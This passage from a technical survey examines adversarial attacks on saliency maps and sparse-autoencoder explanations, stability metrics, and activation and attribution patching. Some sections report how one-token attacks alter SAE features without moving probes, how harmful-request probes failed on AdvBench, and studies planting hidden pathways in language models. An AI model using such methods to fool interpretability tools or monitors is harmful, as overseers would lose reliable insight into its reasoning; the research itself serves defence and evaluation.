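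Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that highlighted words could be the words the prediction depends on or words that are enough to support it. The comprehensiveness test deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. The sufficiency test keeps only those words and again measures the fall. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

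If either "superb" or "moving" is enough for a positive label, a map that highlights only one of them scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. An attack might move the highlight from one word to the other. Both maps would correctly identify a sufficient word, so the change would not prove that the method had failed or that the network's reasoning had changed.

### Explanations that should change

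An explanation that stayed the same under every small change to the input would also stay the same under small changes that flip the label. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend making explanations as stable as they can be while remaining faithful to the model.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, test explanations with attacks that change the predicted label. They argue that the model's reasoning must then have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. Their argument assumes only that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, which is the half of the prediction assumption that Ju and colleagues do not dispute.

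Manna and Sett define adversarial sensitivity as the distance between the explanations before and after such an attack:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is a rank correlation that works for texts with different numbers of words. The distance is 0 if the order of importance stays the same, about 0.5 if the two orders are unrelated, and 1 if the order is reversed. The attacks replaced words with similar ones, altered characters, or swapped details such as names and numbers. Manna and Sett kept only altered texts for which the model's confidence in the new label was at least 70 per cent.

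The table shows the average distances for BERT on SST-2. Manna and Sett tested Integrated Gradients with and without an extra multiplication by the input.

| Method | Similar words | Altered characters | Swapped details |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
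| Integrated Gradients × Input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The plain gradient was also the least sensitive method for the other model and data sets tested. Such low distances would count in its favour on a stability test.

A high distance does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Random rankings would score about 0.5, well above the plain gradient and about the same as Integrated Gradients. Distances far above 0.5 mean that the order has partly reversed, which could happen just because words that supported the old label count against the new one. Manna and Sett therefore describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

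An accurate saliency map does not always change when the predicted label changes. A linear classifier, for example, has the same gradient on both sides of its decision boundary, so an accurate map of that gradient should stay the same when the label changes.

Some of the change may also be due to chance. LIME and SHAP use random sampling, so they can give different scores for the same input and model even though the model's reasoning has not changed. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular data sets. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, and on two of the data sets its scores were practically identical from run to run. Comparing the effect of an attack with the variation between repeated runs would show how much of the change is noise.

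### What stability can and cannot establish

Two attribution methods can disagree about how much the same network has changed. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared chest X-ray heatmaps from three networks before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table gives the overlap between the two heatmaps, which is the area highlighted in both divided by the area highlighted in either. LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position by its own gradient.

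| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network according to LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable according to Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 was the least stable according to both. For each network, both methods explained the same images and the same change in weights, so the disagreement must come from the methods. How far a map moves therefore does not directly measure how much the network's reasoning has changed. These results concern fine-tuning rather than input attacks, but the same problem arises whenever someone infers a change in reasoning from a single attribution method.

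Stable saliency maps do not guarantee that a network relies on the right features, as *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes. A network that always relies on an irrelevant background could have very stable maps.

Robust predictions do not guarantee faithful maps either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to stop networks from relying on shortcuts, features that happen to accompany the correct label. One method could make predictions more robust to changes in the shortcuts while making the explanations less faithful. The paper adds that a more faithful explanation better captures how the network currently decides, but does not show that the network uses the intended evidence.

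Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, are more optimistic that robust interpretations will help researchers find faithful ones, though they too consider reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all doctors are male and all males are doctors. A unit active for these people might represent "doctor" or "male", and both interpretations would fit every similar example. Only an example that separates the two, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, can show which is right.

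*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of specified interventions within a set tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those interventions. To interpret an explanation attack, a researcher could apply the same interventions, such as masking certain regions, to the original and attacked images. If the network responded similarly to both but the saliency map had changed, at least one of the maps would be wrong about the effects of masking. If the responses differed between the images as the maps predicted, the attack would have changed what the network relied on. Without suitable training, however, the responses might only reflect the network's unfamiliarity with masked images.

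## Tests of whether activations and explanations move together

Few studies of explanation attacks measure hidden activations, so their results rarely show which row of the two-by-two table an attack belongs in. Finding the row requires two distances for the same pair of inputs, one between their activations and one between their explanations. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) combines the two distances in a ratio.

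One objection to the older practice of dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input is that it assumes a network behaves alike on similar inputs. A two-layer network trained on toy data shows that this assumption can be wrong. Slightly altered copies of a point kept its predicted class, but some had hidden activations that were far from the original point's and resembled those of the other class.

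### Relative stability

Relative input stability (RIS) is the largest relative change in the explanation per relative change in the input:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\|_p, \; \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$$

The maximum is over slightly altered inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class. The vectors are divided entry by entry, $\| \cdot \|_p$ is a norm such as the Euclidean length, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small floor for the denominator. A high value means an unstable explanation, despite the name.

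Relative representation stability (RRS) has the same form, but its denominator uses a hidden layer's activations $a(x)$ instead of the input. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by $\max(\|S(x) - S(x')\|_p, \epsilon_{\min})$, the absolute change in the class scores.

For a single altered input, the representation version splits the instability into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{change in map}}{\text{change in input}} = \frac{\text{change in map}}{\text{change in activations}} \times \frac{\text{change in activations}}{\text{change in input}}$$

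The last factor shows how strongly the network amplifies a change in the image up to the chosen layer. The factor before it shows how much the map changes for a given change in the activations. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound. If $L_1$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then

$$\text{RIS} \le L_1 \, \frac{\|x\|}{\|a(x)\|} \, \text{RRS}$$

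They print the fraction inverted, but their derivation leads to this form. It also requires each relative change to be a ratio of two norms, such as $\|x - x'\| / \|x\|$, and the bound can fail if the division is entry by entry. In the two-unit network from the discussion of ReLU flips, moving from (1, 1.01) to (1, 1) gives an entry-by-entry RIS of 151, while the right-hand side of the bound is 15.

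Agarwal and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, with random scores as a control. They used three tabular data sets about people: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, whose income the model predicts). On each data set they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. They drew 100 test points and made 50 altered copies of each by adding Gaussian noise to continuous features and occasionally changing binary ones.

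On the Adult data, the bound as they calculated it always held and was on average 233 per cent above the measured value. SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations by the representation and output measures (RRS and ROS), beating the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average. But they set both SmoothGrad's noise and the test's noise to 0.05, and averaging over noise should help most against changes of a similar size. They also found that the median for the input measure (RIS) was always lower than the medians for RRS and ROS. We can learn little about the methods from this, because the three denominators measure different things.

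### What the ratio leaves out

The experiments used random noise, so they do not show what an attacker could achieve. Fifty random copies are unlikely to include the most damaging direction even for a table with a few dozen columns, let alone for a photograph. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) has the same limitation by design. It defines the stability score as $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation under small, non-adversarial Gaussian noise. Because $\Delta$ is an average, the score can be high even if noise in one rare direction would completely change the explanation.

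Entry-by-entry division fails when an entry is zero. Binary features are often zero, and so is the activation of any ReLU unit that is off. The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ doesn't help, because it applies to the whole norm rather than to each entry. Agarwal and colleagues mostly avoid the problem for hidden layers by using the sums $z$ before the ReLU, which are rarely exactly zero. Using these sums also has the advantage that every sign change counts as a relative change of more than 100 per cent, because a sum must move by more than its own size to change sign. However, a sum that starts close to zero can produce an equally large value without changing sign.

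Ratios of norms avoid most of these zeros. In the two-unit network, moving from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01) changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (−9, 10), a relative explanation change of 14.1. Moving instead to (0.99, 0.996) changes the gradient by the same amount but leaves the output at 1. The table divides 14.1 by different measures of the change inside the network.

| Denominator | Change at (1, 1.01) | Ratio | Change at (0.99, 0.996) | Ratio |
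|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.007 | 2,000 | 0.008 | 1,857 |
| Activations after the ReLU | 0.05 | 283 | 0.014 | 1,000 |
| Sums before the ReLU | 0.10 | 142 | 0.06 | 233 |
| Share of units flipped | 0.5 | 28 | 0.5 | 28 |
| Output, absolute change | 0.05 | 283 | 0 | depends on the floor |

Measured by the activations after the ReLU, the network amplified the input change at (1, 1.01) about 7 times, and the rest of the computation amplified it another 283 times. Measured by the share of flipped units, the factors are 71 and 28. Both pairs multiply to about 2,000, but whether the attribution step appears to be the main source of the amplification depends on the activation measure.

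Taking the maximum makes this worse, because the ratio based on activations after the ReLU has no upper limit just past the second unit's boundary. Its reported value would depend on how close one of the 50 samples happened to fall to that boundary. If the ratio uses the sums before the ReLU instead, it can't exceed 283 from this starting point, because the second sum must first rise from −0.05 to zero.

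A ratio also doesn't show which cell of the two-by-two table a pair of inputs belongs in. A ratio of 10 can come from a relative map change of 0.01 and an activation change of 0.001, when the map and activations have hardly moved, or from a map change of 1 and an activation change of 0.1, when both have moved.

Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, show how much depends on the choice of layer and output. They applied the three measures to CAM and Grad-CAM maps for a network that recognises human actions from the positions of joints in video. They used the class scores as the representation and the probabilities as the output, whereas Agarwal and colleagues treat the class scores as the output. The probabilities barely changed even when they displaced joints by up to 80 centimetres, and ROS reached values on the order of ten million. An explanation attack that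 keeps the output constant would have the same effect, so a huge ROS may only confirm that the output stayed constant.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, control for the output differently, by comparing explanations only between inputs with similar scores for the predicted class. They train a generative network for each image to produce such inputs. For each of three image collections, they tested each method on a well-trained and a badly trained network (83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, for instance). Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure placed Integrated Gradients last for the accurate CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the inaccurate one.

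The ranking of methods can be consistent across networks without being correct. The measure is the average Euclidean distance between maps, so unless the maps are first put on a common scale, a method with larger scores tends to look less robust on every network. The condition on the output is also loose. The examples allow the class score to differ by up to 5, and changing one score by 5 while the others stay fixed changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 148. Similar scores also don't imply similar hidden activations.

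### Recording both distances

Recording activation distance and explanation distance separately avoids the problems of a ratio. The three tests below are based on the definitions of these distances. None of the attack studies discussed so far ran them in full, although the X-Shift attack on CLIP models came close to one by keeping the summary vector near its original label.

The simplest test works as follows:

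1. Attack an image and check that the predicted class has not changed.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of the original in which every input number moves up or down by as much as the attacker was allowed. Keep those with the original predicted class.
3. For the attacked image and each random copy, record the explanation distance from the original.
4. At every layer, record the relative Euclidean distance between activations and the share of units that flipped.
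5. Repeat with weaker and stronger noise, and calculate the rank correlation between the two kinds of distance separately for each image and layer.

Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size shows whether the attack moved the activations further than chance would. It probably did, even if the attacker wasn't trying to change them. For a unit with 576 equally weighted inputs, changes that all push the sum in the same direction move it 24 times as far as random changes of the same size typically do.

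The noise should therefore also vary in strength. For each image, plotting explanation distance against activation distance for the noisy copies gives a curve, and the attacked image can be compared with copies whose activations moved equally far. If its map changed much more than theirs, the attack moved the activations in a direction that has an unusually large effect on the map. If the attacked image lies on the curve, the attack changed the map no more than noise that moved the activations equally far. The curve may still be steep, as Ghorbani and colleagues' results for random noise suggest.

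The flip count is worth recording because the plain gradient of a ReLU network changes only when units switch on or off, regardless of how far the activations move. Weighting each flip by its effect on the gradient would make the test circular, because the weighted count would be calculated from the same quantities as the saliency map and would therefore track it.

Maps from SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP also need a baseline for the variation between runs. Conti and colleagues estimate the distribution of each feature's score from repeated runs and measure the separation of two features as one minus the overlap of their distributions. For bell-shaped distributions whose averages are two standard deviations apart, the separation is about 0.81. An explanation is *k*-stable if its top *k* features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. In their experiments, separation was lower among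 the least important features. A distance between explanations that compares only the top *k* features would therefore exclude reorderings that could happen without any attack.

A high correlation at one layer does not show that this layer caused the map to change, because a change in an earlier layer can alter both this layer's activations and the map. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an intervention.

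### Attacking with the activations held in place

A researcher can add a penalty for moving the activations to the usual attack problem, leaving its conditions on $\delta$ and the predicted class unchanged:

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(E(x), E(x + \delta)\big) - \mu \sum_{l} \frac{\|a_l(x + \delta) - a_l(x)\|_2^2}{\|a_l(x)\|_2^2}$$

Here $a_l$ are the activations of layer $l$. Running the attack with a series of values for $\mu$ shows how large an explanation distance the attacker can still achieve as the activation distance shrinks. If the map still changes drastically when the activations move no further than they do under faint noise, the attack does not need large activation changes. If the explanation distance falls with the activation distance, the original attack probably depended on those changes.

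The penalty should cover every layer, because otherwise the attacker can shift the changes to an unpenalized layer. It should also use a measure that does not decide the result in advance. In the two-unit network, limiting Euclidean distance never stops an attack on the plain gradient, whereas banning flips always does. A more informative experiment would let the attacker flip a limited share of the units.

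Counting flips gives the optimiser no slope to follow, but a smooth substitute is available. If $s_j$ is 1 for a unit that was on and −1 for one that was off, the penalty

$$\sum_j \max\big(0, \; -s_j \, z_j(x + \delta)\big)$$

is zero as long as no sum crosses zero and grows with the distance by which any sum has crossed.

One successful attack proves that the map can change while the activations stay within the limit, but a failed attack may only mean that the penalty made the optimisation harder. Before drawing conclusions from a failure, a researcher should allow more steps, start from several random points, and use softplus units when computing the steps.

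The reverse attack maximises the activation distance and penalises changes in the map. ADV² is similar, except that it aims to change the prediction. If the reverse attack succeeds with the prediction held constant, the network's state can change without a matching change in the map. Euclidean distance is again a poor measure, because in a ReLU network without biases, brightening the image by scaling up its pixel values would change every active unit but leave the plain gradient unchanged. Measuring the angle between activation vectors avoids this problem. A probe that detects a relevant concept in the activations could help check whether the change in them matters.

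### Restoring one layer at a time

Neither kind of attack shows where in the network the damage to the map arises. Activation patching, a technique from language model research, addresses questions of this kind. The researcher saves some of a model's internal activations on one input and inserts them while the model runs on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting activations from the Louvre prompt makes the model favour "Paris" over "Rome" for the Colosseum prompt, those activations carry information about the landmark.

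Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery of the original behaviour. An analogous score for heatmaps would be

$$R_l = 1 - \frac{D\big(E(x), E_l\big)}{D\big(E(x), E(x')\big)}$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $E_l$ is its map after clean values have been restored at layer $l$.

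Gradient maps need some care, because a saved activation is a constant. If it simply replaces the current value, no gradient can flow through it to the image and the map becomes zero. The remedy is to add the difference between the clean and attacked activations to the layer as a fixed offset, which corrects the values and leaves the backward pass intact. In a ReLU network in which each layer feeds only the next, restoring layer $l$ in this way gives

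$$W_1^\top M_1(x') \cdots W_l^\top M_l(x') \; W_{l+1}^\top M_{l+1}(x) \cdots W_L^\top M_L(x)\, w_c$$

All layers above $l$ receive clean activations, so their on/off masks are clean. Layer $l$ and the layers below it keep the masks of the attacked image. As the restored layer moves from the top of the network towards the image, clean masks replace attacked ones one layer at a time, and a jump in $R_l$ marks a layer whose masks matter to the attack.

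A researcher can also restore the masks directly, leaving the activations as they are and using the clean mask at one layer and attacked masks at all others in the backward pass. Restoring the masks in every layer, however, must bring back the clean gradient, because the weights have not changed and the masks were the only part of the formula that depended on the image. That result would therefore not be evidence about the attack. Grad-CAM has a similar problem in networks like ResNet-50, where restoring the last feature maps must restore the map for the same class.

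Such a test can easily mislead, as the two-unit network shows. Suppose an attack moves the input from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01). Restoring the clean activations after the ReLU leaves the gradient at (−9, 10), because the gradient still passes through the attacked mask. Restoring the sums before the ReLU switches the second unit off and returns the gradient to (1, 0). The recovery score is therefore 0 or 1 depending on which side of the ReLU the researcher intervenes, and both scores follow from the formula before the test is run. The pattern of recovery is informative only in deeper networks, where some masks remain attacked.

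### Restoring and inserting give different answers

The test can also run in the other direction, by inserting activations from the attacked image into the run on the clean image, and the two directions often give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoration as a test of which activations are sufficient to bring a behaviour back, and insertion as a test of which are necessary to maintain it.

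Restoring clean masks in the attacked run and inserting attacked masks into the clean run can give different results, because a path contributes to a gradient only if every unit on it is on. Suppose a path through unit A in one layer and unit B in the next adds 5 to a pixel's gradient, and the attack switches both units off. Restoring either unit's mask alone has no effect because the other unit still blocks the path, but inserting either unit's attacked mask into the clean run removes the whole 5. If the attack instead opens a new path by switching both units on, restoring either unit closes the path, and inserting either one has no effect. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would miss one of the two cases.

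Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for the disagreement. For an outcome $Y$, the effect found by insertion exceeds the effect found by restoration by an interaction term:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{inserted}} + Y_{\text{attacked}}$$

When the attack closes the path, the interaction is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5, which is the entire effect. In language models, the two versions ranked attention heads almost identically when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, with a rank correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

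Explanation attacks change the image only slightly, but even small changes in activations do not guarantee that the interaction will be small and the two versions will agree. For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the distance the patched component moved, times the distance the rest of the network moved, times the largest curvature between them. The interaction is zero if everything downstream is linear plus a constant. The bound does not apply where the gradient of a ReLU network jumps, because the curvature there is not finite.

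### When a restored map returns for the wrong reason

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several ways patching can mislead. The clean value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a combination of units instead of a single activation vector.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examine interventions that produce activations outside a network's natural range. Suppose a network's natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining one coordinate from one natural point with the other coordinate from another can produce a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside anything the network normally encounters. They call this departure harmless if the later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates pathways that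 natural inputs never use. Restoring a complete layer in a network without skip connections avoids the problem in the forward pass, because the later layers receive the same activations as for the clean image. Restoring only some units or channels does not avoid it. Even with a complete layer, a backward pass that mixes clean and attacked masks may not give the gradient at any real image.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether bad interventions can be caught by checking how far the patched activations lie from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could trigger them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions and knew for each one whether a success had depended on a planted pathway.

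Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a local approximation of the natural surface scored below chance, from 0.21 to 0.46. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were.

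A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen reran the model with every later unit confined to the range it occupies in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

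Researchers could run a similar check when they restore parts of a layer in an image classifier. It might matter even more for the constrained attack. When Liu and Chen optimised interventions on models with detectable planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Optimising an attack to change a map without moving the measured activations similarly favours changes that the measure misses. The danger may be smaller in models without planted pathways, however. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range, although the figure reached about 30 per cent for one type of intervention on Qwen2.5-7B.

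Restoration results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by adding Gaussian noise to the key words or by replacing them with similar words. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring a group of layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states where its usual mechanisms break down. Restoration scores for attacked and noisy images could differ for the same reason.

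For a model attack, restoration would mean copying the original network's activations into the manipulated network while both process the same image. If the attacker changed only the weights for a feature that is always zero in the data, the two networks' activations already match. Restoring them leaves the saliency map manipulated, which suggests that the weights are the cause.

### The cost of exact tests and the errors of a shortcut

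Restoring whole layers takes only a few dozen runs per image, but restoring units one by one can take tens of thousands. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from a single backward pass. If $M$ is the outcome of interest and $\delta_a$ is the difference between the saved and current activations, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta_a$$

This is essentially Gradient × Input applied to hidden activations, with the current activations as the baseline, and it inherits the weaknesses of gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

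$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_a^\top H \delta_a + \text{remainder}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activations. Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

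Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic term for the whole network, either once or in five smaller steps. The table gives the mean error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
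|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In the last row, the activations moved so far that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Errors also change which components look important. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

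Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the estimate to find untrustworthy estimates without running the exact test. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of those it flagged were wrong by that much.

Attribution patching and this warning both fail for the plain gradient map of a ReLU network. The outcome is the map itself, whose slopes are zero, the same problem that led attackers to use softplus. Attribution patching therefore predicts that restoring a unit has no effect. For the two-unit network, it would predict no change, although restoring the sums before the ReLU changes the gradient by (−10, 10). The second derivatives are also zero, so the correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes smooth activation functions, so attribution patching is more plausible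 for vision transformers with GELU. Even there, attackers look for places where the map changes rapidly, which is where a linear estimate is least reliable.

Another option is to combine many estimates with a few exact measurements. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors in the estimates follow patterns. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Within a prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign, so the median error in a small exact sample could be used to correct the other estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. Errors also recurred across prompts for the same task, and corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error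 in average effects on factual questions by 75 to 79 per cent.

For a ReLU gradient map, the correction within a single image would be useless. Every estimate starts at zero, so adding the same median to all of them would give every unmeasured unit the same estimated effect. Corrections learned across images could help if attacks relied on the same units each time, but this reuse would need to be checked first because attackers tailor each change to one image.

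### Which results would support which cell

The thresholds for "close" and "moves" can come from the noisy copies. For example, a layer's activations count as having moved if their distance exceeds that of 95 per cent of copies with barely visible noise. The same rule can apply to the map. The table shows the expected result of each test for an input attack under these thresholds.

| Cell | Paired distances | Attacks with a penalty | Restoration |
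|---|---|---|---|
| Activations close, explanation close | Both distances stay within the range of faint noise at every layer | Neither the constrained nor the reverse attack succeeds | No change in the map to undo |
| Activations close, explanation moves | The map moves much more than under noise with the same activation distance | The constrained attack still succeeds at a very small activation distance | The map returns at layers whose activations hardly moved |
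| Activations move, explanation close | Activation distance is large, explanation distance is not | The reverse attack succeeds | No change in the map to undo |
| Activations move, explanation moves | Both distances are large, and the attacked image lies near the noise curve | The constrained attack keeps failing despite more steps and restarts | The map returns at layers whose activations moved a lot |

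Restoration identifies the layers that matter, but the distances recorded at those layers are needed to determine which row applies. The row may also depend on the measure used. In the two-unit network, the step to (1, 1.01) belongs in the upper right cell by Euclidean distance and the lower right cell by the share of flipped units.

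## What "the activations did not change" can mean: evidence from sparse autoencoders

A claim that an attack changed the explanation but not the activations can refer to the whole activation vector, its on/off pattern, or a single concept that a probe detects. Sparse autoencoders are useful for examining such claims because their explanations depend only on the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a short list of features. At each layer, the model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers. The SAE computes

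$$z = \phi(Wh + b)$$

Each row of $W$ belongs to one feature, and there are far more features than entries in $h$. The entries of $Wh + b$ are the features' scores, and $\phi$ sets most of them to zero. A ReLU keeps the positive scores, TopK keeps only the $k$ highest, and JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. A second layer reconstructs $h$ from $z$, and the autoencoder is trained to make this reconstruction accurate with few active features. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example, as "harmful requests".

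Computing $z$ from $h$ uses no backward pass and no baseline. Once $W$ and $b$ are fixed, the same $h$ always gives the same $z$, so an input attack can change $z$ only by changing $h$.

As with heatmaps, identical activations can still come with different explanations, because two SAEs can describe the same $h$ differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that when researchers train the same SAE design on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations, while the others respond mainly to rare surface patterns.

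### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs for the language models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. They took texts from AdvBench (harmful requests), AG News (business headlines), SST2 (positive sentences from film reviews) and a generated set of sentences about art and the humanities. For each combination of model, SAE and text collection, they used 200 texts, each paired with an unrelated one. Every attack replaced or added a single token, and they averaged the results over all positions in the text.

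They measured the overlap between the most active features before and after the change. One token reduced this overlap to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. When they aimed for the features of the unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with those features. Attacks on individual features succeeded for over 60 per cent of the features selected, and for about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch a feature off. Attacks consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the features with the lowest values, probably because many of these never activate on any text.

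Li and colleagues also provide a baseline without an attacker. They had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average feature overlap with the original was 66 to 73 per cent, depending on the model and SAE, so a harmless rewording removed about 30 per cent of the features. But the synonyms never switched the individually selected features on or off.

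Changing one token also changes a sizable share of the input, because the business headlines have only 5 to 10 tokens. In one example, the attack replaces part of a company's name, so a good description of the headline should change too. By contrast, the image attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues changed pixels too slightly for people to see.

Individual features are often more reliable on ordinary text than the overlap figures suggest. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature activated on those as well. Of 1,347 easily interpretable features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable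 from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent for real examples, so flaws in the new texts do not explain the failures. But the study excluded rare features and those that did not activate reliably on shortened examples, which probably favoured simple and stable ones.

### What the probe measured

Li and colleagues say that their attacks manipulate the SAE's explanation without notably affecting the language model's activations. Their main evidence comes from linear probes. For each model and collection, they trained a probe to detect one broad concept, such as whether a headline is about business. Each probe was at least 90 per cent accurate on the original texts. They then ran it on 600 attacked texts and recorded how much more often it missed the concept. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

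| Collection | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| AG News | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| SST2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Art and humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

They also read the models' own summaries of some attacked texts and found that these rarely mentioned the new token.

The probe results are good evidence that the broad concept survived, but weak evidence that $h$ stayed where it was. A linear probe calculates $u \cdot h + c$ and detects the concept if the result is positive. In Llama3-8B, $h$ has 4,096 entries, so it can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the result. Even movement along $u$ changes the classification only if the result changes sign. The probe results do not include the distance between the original and attacked vectors.

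The concepts are also hard to remove by changing a single token. If an attack changes one word of a headline about profits and shares, the other words still indicate business. A probe may also respond to typical wording rather than to the concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful requests in Gemma-3 models were at least 98.8 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but only 12 to 34 per cent accurate on AdvBench. Li and colleagues avoided that drop by training a separate probe for each collection, but a probe that had learned typical wording would also give steady results when one word changed.

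Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how much of a vector a successful probe can leave unexplained. They generated scenes containing four people and two animals and passed them through DINOv3, a vision transformer. Linear probes recovered the 12 position coordinates from its summary vector with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. A linear prediction in the other direction, from the coordinates to the vector, explained only 18 per cent of the vector's variance.

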